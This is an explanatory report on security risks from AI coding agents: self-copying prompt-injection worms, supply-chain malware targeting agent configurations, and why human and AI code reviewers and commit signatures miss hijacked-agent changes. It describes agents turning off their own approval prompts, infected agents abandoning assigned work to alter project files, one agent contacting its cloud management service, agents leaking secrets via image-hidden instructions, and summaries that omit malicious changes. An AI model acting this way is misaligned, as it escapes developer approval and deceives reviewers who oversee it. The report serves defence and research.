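Each course of action exploited a flaw that let the agent run a program without the developer's approval. GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval requests, the flaw Microsoft fixed in August. Amazon's Kiro could edit its configuration to permit every command. Amp could add a fake tool server (a program that gives an agent extra tools) to its configuration. Amazon Q Developer could run a file-search command that could start other programs.

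All four vendors had fixed these flaws by the time the post appeared, so AgentHopper is a proof of concept that doesn't threaten up-to-date copies of those tools. Rehberger tested it in his own environment and made the program ask for his approval before it changed each repository. He doesn't say how often an agent obeyed or how long a chain of infections could become. The attack would work again only if somebody found new flaws of the same type, or if enough developers let their agents run every command without asking.

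The agent has to obey only once on each machine. The downloaded program then does the copying and pushing with whatever access the developer has. Rehberger therefore recommends mostly ordinary defences, such as branch protection and a passphrase on the keys that developers use to push and sign commits. A passphrase makes it harder for malware to use those keys without the developer noticing.

### CopyPasta, a licence that the agent copies

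A few days later, in *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer described a worm that needs no separate program because the agent itself copies the planted text. The text was disguised as a software licence called CopyPasta, whose terms required a copy in every file of the project.

Yeung put this text in a hidden comment in the README of a template project and asked Cursor to build something from the template. Cursor's code included a line that contacted HiddenLayer's website, as the supposed licence required. Cursor also wrote a new README with the same hidden comment. If the developer published the result, anyone who used it with a coding agent could end up with the comment in their own project.

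The disguise is plausible because projects often require a licence notice in every file, and Yeung thinks that models trained to help with code take licensing seriously. Three other coding tools, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text, though some interfaces displayed it to the user, who could then have stopped the copying. Yeung concedes that a worm that changes many files at once is fairly easy to notice.

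CopyPasta can spread without a flaw in the product or a stolen credential, but only as fast as developers commit and publish their agents' work. Each developer has a chance to notice it before doing so. Yeung shows one generation of copying, from the template to the new project, and gives no success rate.

### Measuring how well an instruction spreads

Neither demonstration showed how reliably agents pass an instruction on, or whether it stays intact after several copies. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues measured this in *Mind Viruses* (August 2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on to others. Their agents communicated through messages and kept files between sessions. The experiments did not use commits to carry the virus, so they provide evidence about agents' willingness to spread an instruction but little evidence about how it would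 spread through a repository.

In the coding experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks. Five were ordinary coding agents. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before any request) gave it a cause to promote. Papadopoulos and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.5, write these system prompts and rework them over about nine generations, keeping the ones that spread best. The causes were whale conservation, AI welfare, one country's dominance and AI dominance over people.

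Each agent also had a private memory file. At the end of the session, the agent received a warning that it was about to lose its context and could write a final note. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it clearly argued for the cause in this file.

The two harmless causes spread among agents running on nearly all the models tested. AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. The causes spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would have had to convert the rest.

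Some infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and changed the shared files instead. One noted in its memory that it had altered the core logic of a project file to serve the cause. An agent also wrote a script to add the cause's manifesto to the top of every file in the folder, much as AgentHopper did with its text. More dangerous actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent tried to contact the service that manages its cloud machine.

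### The identity file and the warning

A second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost their context, keeping only the files on their own machines. Each newly infected agent then exchanged messages with a fresh one. One of the files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's identity and goals. The program around the model adds it to the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can rewrite it. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this setup from OpenClaw, the agent that someone added to the cline release in February.

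This time most of the tests used a concrete action instead of a cause. One planted text made the agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, one made it delete the user's files, and one made it run an install script from an unknown source. The fourth, which came closest to sabotaging a codebase, made the agent alter the machine's Git commands to silently add a mark to every file the user committed. The mark is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to add code.

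All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the infection rate depended heavily on where the agent had saved the text. In 88 percent of the meetings after the first, the infected agent had the text in its identity file, and it infected its partner 55 percent of the time. In the other 12 percent, it had saved the text in another file, and it infected its partner 17 percent of the time. Most of the failures in this second group happened because the agent, which had no reminder in its system prompt, never tried to pass the text on.

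At a rate of 55 percent, an agent that meets two others infects 1.1 of them on average, which is enough for the number of infections to grow. A coding agent's instruction file is much like SOUL.md in that the agent loads it in every session. The result suggests that a self-copying instruction would spread further through AGENTS.md than through an ordinary README, although the experiment didn't include either file.

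Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped the spread by adding a short warning paragraph to the identity file. It described mind viruses and told the agent not to comply if someone asked it to do something and pass it on. None of the four texts spread among agents with this paragraph. The researchers then evolved new texts against it, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one agent. Some of the warned agents convinced the infected agent to clean its file.

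The warning works so well because these texts have to include an instruction to spread them, and the agent has learned to look for that instruction. AgentHopper's text could leave it out, since a program does the copying after the agent has run it, so the warning might miss such a text. In a simulated social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get messages to spread on their own. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash with a combined attack, in which an install script overwrote the agent's identity file.

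Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own identity file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted unless its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The researchers had evolved the texts to work on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and texts evolved against GPT-5.4 might have worked better on it.

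They also searched for mind viruses in 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 2,000 posts tried to spread something this way, but the researchers found no clear case of transmission from agent to agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity died out soon after they stopped.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but limited for now. One of their reasons, which applies directly to coding agents, is that whoever controls one agent in a team usually has access to the machine they all share, and so has little need to persuade the other agents.

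### From Mini Shai-Hulud to Miasma

Credential-stealing malware doesn't need to persuade anyone. The first such worm on npm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026). A group known as TeamPCP followed it with Mini Shai-Hulud. VentureBeat reports at least seven waves of that worm between March and May 2026, including one in which 639 malicious npm package versions had valid provenance records.

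On 19 May the campaign reached durabletask, Microsoft's software kit for long-running cloud jobs. An attacker uploaded three malicious versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, within 35 minutes. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, found no matching release on GitHub and no run of the project's release workflow. The attacker had a working publishing credential, so they did not need to make a commit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026) attributes the uploads to a compromised maintainer account.

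A program that imported one of these versions on Linux downloaded and ran the malware. The malware collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub, password managers and many developer tools, then tried to run on other machines in the victim's cloud accounts. Less than two hours after the first upload, Microsoft confirmed that the packages had been removed.

TeamPCP had published the worm's source code that month, so anyone could adapt it. Miasma, an adapted version, appeared on 1 June in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant*. Two days later it infected dozens more packages and began writing directly to GitHub repositories.

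SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that on 3 June the same malicious commit landed in five repositories of a maintainer called icflorescu within 49 seconds. The commit was made to look like a dependency update by GitHub's own automation, and its message included a tag to skip CI workflows. It added the malware, a 4.3-megabyte script, and set up five ways to start it. Four used settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, and the fifth replaced the project's test command.

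GitHub's logs later showed that the attacker's commits came through an access token that icflorescu's command-line tool had obtained in January, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May. But GitHub lets several tokens share one authorisation, and he hadn't revoked that authorisation, so the January token still worked. SafeDep thinks an infected npm package had stolen the token in an earlier wave.

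### The commit to Azure/durabletask

On 5 June a similar commit appeared in the durabletask repository itself. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that it added five files and did not change the source code, although its message described a technical change to the code. The attacker backdated the commit to March 2020, which SafeDep thinks was meant to hide it among commits of the same age on a dormant branch.

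The commit was under the name of the contributor whose credentials the attacker had used in May. Kurmi writes that Microsoft may not have replaced all of that person's credentials, the worm may have stolen new ones, or the attacker may have used someone else's token and forged the name. SafeDep says the attacker used a token stolen from this contributor, but neither SafeDep nor Kurmi says when it was stolen.

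Three of the four tools that this commit targeted could run the malware without the attacker having to persuade an agent. Claude Code and Gemini CLI let a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically when a session starts. VS Code lets a project define a task that runs when someone opens the folder. The planted files used these features as intended, so the program around the model executed the malware whether or not the model could recognise planted instructions. The VS Code task also worked against developers who don't use AI.

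Only the file for Cursor was a prompt injection. It was a rule that told the agent to run the script as part of setting up the project, and a hijack took place only if the agent followed it. Miasma mostly exploited the tools around agents, so describing it simply as a worm that hijacks AI agents is misleading.

Later versions may rely on persuasion more often. Miasma's source code has since become public too. Dataminr reports that Miasma targets 15 coding agents and can write both hooks and prompt injections into their configuration files.

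SafeDep says that opening an infected project was enough to run the malware. Claude Code prompts developers to confirm that they trust a project, but someone who has chosen to work on a Microsoft repository will probably do so. Kurmi compares the new hooks to install scripts. Security tools have monitored install scripts for years, but many developers still assume that downloading and reading source code is safe.

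### Were all 73 Microsoft repositories infected?

Several hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's organisations. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists them and reports that GitHub disabled them all within 105 seconds, apparently by an automated process. Some later accounts treated all 73 as infected. The Next Web wrote that the worm "hit" 73 repositories, and Pires, Zi and colleagues (2026) made the same claim in their headline, *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, though the commit they analyse is the one to durabletask.

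The original evidence supports only the claim that GitHub disabled 73 repositories. Kurmi confirmed through GitHub's API that GitHub had blocked every repository on the list for breaching its terms of service, but described a malicious commit in just one. OpenSourceMalware had not seen the repositories' contents and called the link to Miasma circumstantial. SafeDep found the planted files in durabletask and at least one other Microsoft repository, llm-fine-tuning. In an update to the May article, Kurmi referred to "several" infected Microsoft repositories without giving a number.

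Microsoft also did not confirm 73 infections in its statement. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had temporarily removed "some repositories" while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had restored all of them after review. Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. The best reading is that GitHub disabled 73 repositories, at least two of them contained the malware, and the total number infected has not been established.

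One of the disabled repositories contained the official GitHub Action for deploying programs to Azure Functions, a Microsoft cloud service. Disabling it broke workflows that called the action by its version tag, and more than 20 developers soon reported failed deployments.

Most of the other victims got less attention. SafeDep had published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June. On 11 June it found that 86 still contained the malware, 21 were clean, and 16 were no longer public. A new search found more infected repositories, which by coincidence brought the total back to 123, with 665 infected branches. These repositories included a Nigerian bank's website and students' coursework at the University of Chile.

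Forged authorship made the malicious commits hard to spot. SafeDep catalogued 808 of them, and all but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer. The worm also committed to side branches, using dates that matched each branch's history. The maintainers of one infrastructure project removed the malware from their default branch on 8 June but left it on three others.

### When a worm grows and when it dies out

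Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new machines each infected machine goes on to infect. For a worm that travels through repositories, this is roughly the product of three numbers:

new infections = repositories written × new developers who open each one × chance that the payload runs

Each generation of infections is larger than the last if the product is above one, but if it is below one, the worm eventually dies out unless it has another way to spread.

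SafeDep's second scan gives a rough value for the first number. The 123 repositories belonged to 56 accounts, or about 2.2 per account. This only approximates the number of repositories per infected machine, because it leaves out those that their owners had already cleaned and many that GitHub's search doesn't cover. The other two numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose two new developers open each infected repository before anyone cleans it, and the payload runs half the time. Suppose also that every machine it runs on holds a credential that can push commits.

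The product is then 2.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.2. One infected machine leads to about 52 new infections in the fifth generation. The table shows how different controls would change this.

| Control | Repositories written | New developers per repository | Chance that the payload runs | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Agents refuse all planted text, but hooks still run | 2.2 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.65 |
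| Each credential can write to only one repository | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tools ask before they run a project's hooks | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Required review blocks the push in three of four repositories | 0.55 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The second row assumes that a quarter of the infections depend on an agent obeying instructions, as they do with Miasma's Cursor rule. The worm would then keep growing even if agents always refused. For CopyPasta, the same refusal would reduce the product to zero, because it has no other way to spread.

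Asking before running hooks and requiring review can each bring the product below one in this example. If the tools ask first, the worm shrinks as long as developers approve hooks rarely enough to keep the chance below about 23 percent. Required review does more because it stops a stolen credential from writing to the repository at all, but it has to cover every branch that developers open, since Miasma wrote to whatever branches it could reach. Limiting each credential to one repository only holds the worm steady here, though it would combine well with either of the other two controls.

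Quick removal could also work, because fewer developers would open each infected repository. In this example, that number would have to fall from two to below 0.9. Quick removal is hard to rely on, since 70 percent of the repositories on SafeDep's list were still infected six days after publication.

Miasma's rate of spread through repositories is unknown, and each infection may have led to fewer than one new infection on average. The worm also spread through npm packages, and the one infection that SafeDep traced to its source probably began there. Neither SafeDep nor Kurmi identifies a developer who caught Miasma by opening an infected repository and then infected others. Kurmi mentions this route only as one possible explanation of the second durabletask attack. Many of the malicious commits could have been made with tokens that earlier waves had stolen through packages.

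### Lemmer-Webber's forecast of an agent worm

On 5 March 2026, soon after the cline release and the hackerbot-claw campaign, the free-software developer Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted an AI agent worm in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. Lemmer-Webber expected the worm to start in an open-source project that used AI to review or write code, then spread to other projects using credentials it found on developers' machines. Because a language model would drive the worm, its behavior would be unpredictable, and it would probably change its technique from one attack to the next.

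Miasma came three months later and fits part of this description. It used stolen credentials to spread among open-source projects. Through the VS Code task and the test command, it also reached people who had never chosen to use an AI agent, which Lemmer-Webber had warned was likely. But nothing in SafeDep's or Kurmi's analyses shows that it started with a hijacked review or coding agent.

Miasma fits the prediction of a worm driven by a language model less well than it fits the other predictions. Its operators recompiled the malware for different victims, so the main file varied, but the small files that launched it stayed the same. SafeDep found the infected repositories by searching for those small files. Miasma is better evidence that attackers will use coding tools to launch ordinary malware than that the kind of agent worm Lemmer-Webber described now exists.

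In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, when agents passed on an idea in their own words, it often lost its original content. A text about American dominance became, several agents later, one about the operating system and processors the agents were running on. The texts that lasted told each agent to copy them word for word. These results suggest that a worm that rewrites itself at every step would be harder to match against known samples but might also lose the instruction that makes it harmful. An attacker could have the model vary the disguise and copy the rest exactly, but defenders could then search for the part that stays the same.

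## Why reviewers miss a hijacked agent's changes

Required review can stop a worm that pushes commits with a stolen credential. But when a hijacked agent opens an ordinary pull request, stopping the malicious change depends on the reviewer noticing it.

When reviewing a colleague's pull request, reviewers usually assume that the colleague can explain every line, that the description matches the change, and that they have time to read it. A hijacked agent can explain and describe its change falsely, and agents write so much code that reviewers have less time to check.

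### Who explains the change?

Suppose Tomasz is reviewing Ana's fix for the summer bookings and asks why it also changes the login code. Ana would know if she had written the code herself, but if her agent wrote it, she will probably ask the agent, which may well give a useful answer. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given programming tasks in projects with existing flaws often copied those flaws. When asked to explain their flawed code, the agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

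Nobody had told those agents to conceal anything. When a hijacked agent answers Ana, the planted text is still in its prompt and may supply an innocent reason for the change. A fresh session would not have the planted text, but it could only guess from the code why the line was there.

Some contributors don't answer questions at all. In *silly premise* (HenrikH, 2025), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, another commenter, wtarreau, wrote that questions about the context of AI-written vulnerability reports almost never got a response. This is one person's experience with reports, not pull requests, but reviewers who ask about agent-written code could also get no reply.

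Attackers have long used false descriptions to hide malicious changes. The PHP attacker, for example, called his backdoor a typo fix. With a coding agent, Ana may submit a description she did not write, and Tomasz will trust it because it comes from her. The planted text can affect both the code and the description. In NVIDIA's test, Codex added a pause to the code and left it out of its summary. A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. If it accurately describes eleven changes and omits the twelfth, Tomasz has to read the whole diff to notice.

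### Twice as many pull requests for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the average size grew as much as the median, there were about three and a half times as many changed lines per reviewer.

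The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of pull requests that had a written comment from a human reviewer falling from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, since good code needs none, but He and colleagues could not observe how carefully anyone read.

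Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents.

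The measures are even weaker evidence of how closely reviewers read the code. A pull request that nobody reads can merge as easily as one that a reviewer has studied for an hour. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and whoever writes a backdoor tries to hide it. Even if the company found and reverted some backdoors, the revert rate would barely change. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so ten extra reverts in a month would raise the rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

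Reviewers at one company did not appear to scrutinize AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. The drop in human attention therefore affected everybody's code. The company bought AI tools without limits and pushed people to use them, so review has probably changed less elsewhere.

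### Open-source reviews that leave no trace

In open-source projects, agent-written code often gets no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

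*On Autopilot?* also reports that when people worked with AI, projects approved changes from low-ownership contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. This reversed the pattern for people working without AI, where projects took longer to merge changes from contributors with no ownership of the code. The reason is unclear, and the quickly approved changes may simply have been easier. But if the pattern is general, an attacker doesn't need to hijack a senior maintainer's agent to get a quick approval.

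*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a less alarming picture of 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review from another person. The rate for those with AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive AI users accounted for it. Among what the study calls fleet operators (presumably people who run many agents at once), the rate fell below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was already relatively low before agents, at about 50 percent in early 2024. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, much as written reviews thinned out at He's company.

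These studies count reviews and comments rather than planting flaws and measuring how many reviewers find, so how often reviewers catch a hijacked agent's changes remains unknown. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out that a maintainer can read a change carefully and leave no record. The University of Minnesota's experiment did test reviewers with planted flaws, but it used only five patches, all written by people.

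### Things a reviewer does not see

Reviewers also skip certain files, so more time would not fix everything. Trail of Bits hid its change in a lock file for this reason, and the xz attacker used compressed test samples, which nobody could read. Similarly, a reviewer may not open an image, such as a new diagram in the documentation folder, and if he does, he will probably check only that it looks right.

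Other material never appears on the reviewer's screen, such as the hidden text in issues that Nakibly and Babo studied. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), testers used Markdown formatting (the plain-text markup behind GitHub's pages) to get such text past human review and into an assistant that answered GitHub issues. The assistant posted detailed feedback even when an attempt failed, and an attacker could use that feedback to refine the text in his own repository before trying it on the real target. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes text planted at the end of a commit message, where a reader sees it only after expanding the message.

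This kind of hiding conceals the cause of a malicious change but usually not the change itself. If text in issue 41 makes Ana's agent add a backdoor, the backdoor is still in the diff that Tomasz reads, but he has no sign that a stranger asked for it. If someone instead hides instructions in a file that the pull request adds, Tomasz may see nothing wrong and merge the instructions.

### What AI reviewers catch

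An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request, including the lock files, without getting bored. It can also catch mistakes that the same model made. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own flawed code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so even strong models write flaws that they can recognise afterwards. Reviewing code as a separate task is therefore useful even when the same model does it.

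The 69.9 percent comes from accidental flaws of familiar types, which nobody had tried to disguise. The test also covered only flawed code, so it does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms. False alarms matter because a maintainer who gets many of them will start to ignore the reviewer.

AI reviewers have caught deliberate attacks too. Claude found GitInject's planted flaw when the pull request contained no misleading instruction file, and it warned the maintainers of ambient-code about hackerbot-claw's vandalism. But in 2025, Copilot's review missed the removal of a security fix from Django after a bug report had made the removal look reasonable. These cases suggest AI reviewers do best when the code or the text looks malicious in itself.

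### Ghostcommit

In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated an attack that got past AI reviewers by hiding the malicious prompt in an image. The researchers had first tried a pull request that openly told agents to leak the project's secrets file. Two AI reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as high severity before the merge, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

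The researchers then split the attack between an AGENTS.md file and an image. The file, part of the new pull request, contained a harmless-looking project convention that referred agents to the image, which contained the instructions. The AI reviewer never opened the image, according to the title of the group's write-up, which NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* cites.

Nothing happened at the merge, but later a developer gave a coding agent an ordinary task in the same project. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the agent followed the convention, which led it to the image, then read the secrets and wrote them, disguised, into the source code. If the developer published that code, the attacker could recover the secrets from it.

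A reviewer had two chances to stop the attack. The attacker's pull request contained the instructions, and the secrets appeared only in the agent's later change, without the instructions. Someone who looked only at the later change would have seen a strange value in otherwise normal code, submitted under the name of a colleague or the colleague's agent.

The researchers tested coding agents in Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code, as did every other model they tried there. Malwarebytes reports that the program around the model made more difference than the model itself. Similarly, AIShellJack's success rates for one Gemini model differed between Copilot and Cursor. Malwarebytes gives no success rates for Ghostcommit.

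ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets* says that the researchers informed the affected vendors, but mentions no reply or fix. It also reports that 73 percent of merged pull requests in active repositories had no substantive review by a person or a bot. The attacker would not have needed the image where changes are merged without such review.

Having AI reviewers open images could help, but it would also expose them to the planted instructions, which they might follow. Bugbot and CodeRabbit did recognise the plain-text version as an attack. Malwarebytes recommends inspecting non-text attachments and, above all, keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them.

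### When two model-based checks fail together

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30 percent of malicious changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent of malicious changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, 30 percent get past both, the same as with one reviewer. Accidental bugs fall somewhere between these extremes, but an attacker can look for changes that fool both reviewers.

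Two reviewers from different companies may still share a weakness. If neither opens images, both will pass the same malicious image. Both may also read the same instruction file. GitInject showed that a contributor could use such a file to make Claude overlook a flaw, and *What's in Your Agent's Context?* describes a similar attack on Codex. The project's instructions excluded one folder from review, and Codex missed a flaw there that let an attacker run commands. In that workflow, another step approved and merged every change that Codex judged correct, so the attacker didn't have to mislead a person.

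Insecure code already in a project can also mislead both the agent that writes new code and the agent that reviews it. In Sun and colleagues' tests on real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code less often when similar code nearby was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. A reviewer that treats existing code as the standard might accept the copied flaw because it matches. Sun and colleagues did not test this effect on reviewers, and their study excluded deliberate attacks, but they note that an attacker who planted insecure examples would exploit the same tendency.

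An AI reviewer can make matters worse if it holds credentials. Guan, for example, made Anthropic's security reviewer leak its keys. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10.

Restricting the reviewer's tools prevents some thefts but does not protect its judgement. Isbarov and colleagues tried several countermeasures against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. Four of the attacks aimed to make the reviewer miss a flaw, and restricting its tools stopped none of them, because the reviewer needs no tools to leave a flaw out of its review. Allowing the reviewer to advise but not merge kept a wrong verdict from taking effect automatically, but a maintainer who relied on that verdict could still merge the flaw.

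Removing all Markdown files from the reviewer's copy of the project worked better. It stopped the three attacks that used instruction files. It did not stop the attack in the pull request's text, and it broke one of five normal review tasks. A project could instead have the reviewer load instruction files only from the default branch, where a maintainer has already accepted them. That would keep contributors from instructing the reviewer of their own changes, but it would not have protected the developer in the Ghostcommit demonstration, whose agent loaded a malicious file that the project had already merged.

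## What signatures and provenance records prove about an agent's commit

Tomasz may not be able to tell from the code that a stranger influenced it. He can check whose name is on a commit, whose key signed it and, for a release, which source code it was built from. These records help against forgery, but they can all be accurate when a hijacked agent wrote the code, because the agent used its owner's real credentials.

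### Who is behind a commit?

Suppose a stranger plants instructions in issue 41. When Ana asks her agent to fix the issue, it also adds a login route that accepts one extra password. The resulting commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it in the history. These can be different people, as when Lasse Collin committed Jia Tan's work on xz. If the commit is signed, somebody's key produced the signature. An account pushed the commit to GitHub, Ana asked for the fix, and the stranger supplied the instruction behind the backdoor.

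A Git commit records its author, its committer and any signature, but not the account that pushed it. The host authenticates that account and can log which one it was, as GitHub did for Miasma's commits to icflorescu's repositories.

The person who asked for the work appears only if someone or the tool adds a line to the commit message. Git has no standard field for the source of an instruction. Ana's commit message may well mention issue 41, but only as the bug she wanted fixed.

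### What the "Verified" badge means

Signing uses a pair of keys. Ana keeps the private key on her machine and uploads the public key to her GitHub account. When she commits, Git uses the private key to compute a signature that covers the files, the previous commit, the author's and committer's names, and the message. When she pushes, GitHub checks the signature against her public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the commit since it was signed or signed it with a different key. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit that passes gets a "Verified" badge, one that fails is labelled "Unverified", and an unsigned one gets no label by default.

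The badge therefore means that someone or something able to use a registered key signed exactly this commit, not that the key's owner read the code. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Signed Commits Enforcement*, which requires signatures on all commits to protected branches, says GitHub uses the signatures to verify that a trusted contributor created the commit. That is a fair description when people write their own commits, but when an agent commits with Ana's key, GitHub can verify only that the key is hers.

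GitHub users can turn on "vigilant mode", which flags unsigned commits in their name. If somebody else signs a commit that names such a user as its author, GitHub labels it only "Partially verified", because the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent. GitHub couldn't distinguish commits by Ana's agent this way, because a signature made with her key looks the same whoever ran the command.

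### Three valid signatures on one backdoor

Git signs every commit on Ana's laptop automatically. When her hijacked agent commits a backdoor, Git signs the commit with her key, and GitHub shows "Verified" beside her name. A passphrase on the key might trigger a prompt before Git signs. But she has just requested a fix and expects a commit, so she would probably type the passphrase.

If Ana instead assigns issue 41 to GitHub's hosted Copilot agent, the agent signs the commit itself. It has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), which presents the badge as evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. A commit in which the hijacked agent added the backdoor would also carry the badge, because the agent would have made it and nobody would have tampered with it. Before April 2026, a rule requiring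 signed commits kept the agent out of a repository. A team that relied on that rule now needs another way to exclude the agent.

Whether an agent's commits are signed in a CI workflow depends on the settings. If the agent creates its commits through GitHub's API, GitHub can sign them on behalf of the workflow's app, provided the request does not set its own author or committer. According to a release note reproduced in devops-actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025), Anthropic turned this off by default in July 2025, so its action now makes unsigned commits unless a project opts in. Pigweed, an open-source project at Google, opts in so that the bot's commits show as "Verified". If Tidewell's workflow used the same setting, the commit containing the backdoor would also have a valid signature.

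| | Agent on Ana's laptop | Hosted Copilot agent | Agent in a CI workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author shown | Ana | Copilot | Usually a bot |
| Signature | Valid, from Ana's key | Valid, from the agent | Valid if the project has turned signing on |
| Account that pushed | Ana's | Copilot's | The workflow's app |
| Person who asked for the work | Ana, with no separate record | Ana, as co-author | Whoever triggered the run, in the workflow's records |
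| Stranger who planted the text | No field | No field | No field |

### Forged names and later investigations

Signing is still worthwhile, because without it anyone who can push a commit can put any name on it. In June 2025 the blog safnet (2025) showed how easy this is to do with an agent's name. Its author copied Copilot's details from an earlier commit into one of his own, which then looked like Copilot's except that it had no badge. Copilot couldn't sign its commits at the time, so a missing badge didn't show that a commit was fake. Now that Copilot signs everything, a commit in its name without a badge is suspicious.

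A rule requiring signatures would also have blocked the forged PHP commits of 2021, unless the attacker had a trusted key. It would have made Miasma's forgeries harder as well. A thief who has only an access token can't sign with the maintainer's key. But malware on the maintainer's computer may be able to use that key. GitHub also automatically signs edits made through its website, so a thief who can log in there still gets the "Verified" badge.

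Signatures also help after an attack. Suppose Tidewell learns in June that somebody hijacked Ana's agent in March. If the agent had its own key or bot account, the maintainers can list its commits and review only those. If it used Ana's key, they have to review everything she signed from March on. A separate identity doesn't prevent a hijack, but it could save them weeks of work.

GitHub records when it verified each signature, and nobody can edit that record. Investigators can compare it with the date on the commit, which the author can set to anything. If an attacker backdated a signed commit, the two dates would differ. But commits keep their "Verified" badge even after the key's owner revokes the key, including any that a thief signed before the revocation. Signatures can also disappear for innocent reasons. For example, GitHub's "Rebase and Merge" option makes modified copies of the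 commits, which GitHub can't sign for the original committer.

### Co-author lines and session logs

Some tools also mark commits as the work of an agent. Copilot's hosted agent is named as the author of its commits, but VS Code keeps the developer as author and lists Copilot as co-author. Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author* reports that a change on 16 April 2026 turned this on by default for all AI-generated code, including short completions accepted while typing. A co-author credit can therefore mean that Copilot finished one line or wrote the whole change.

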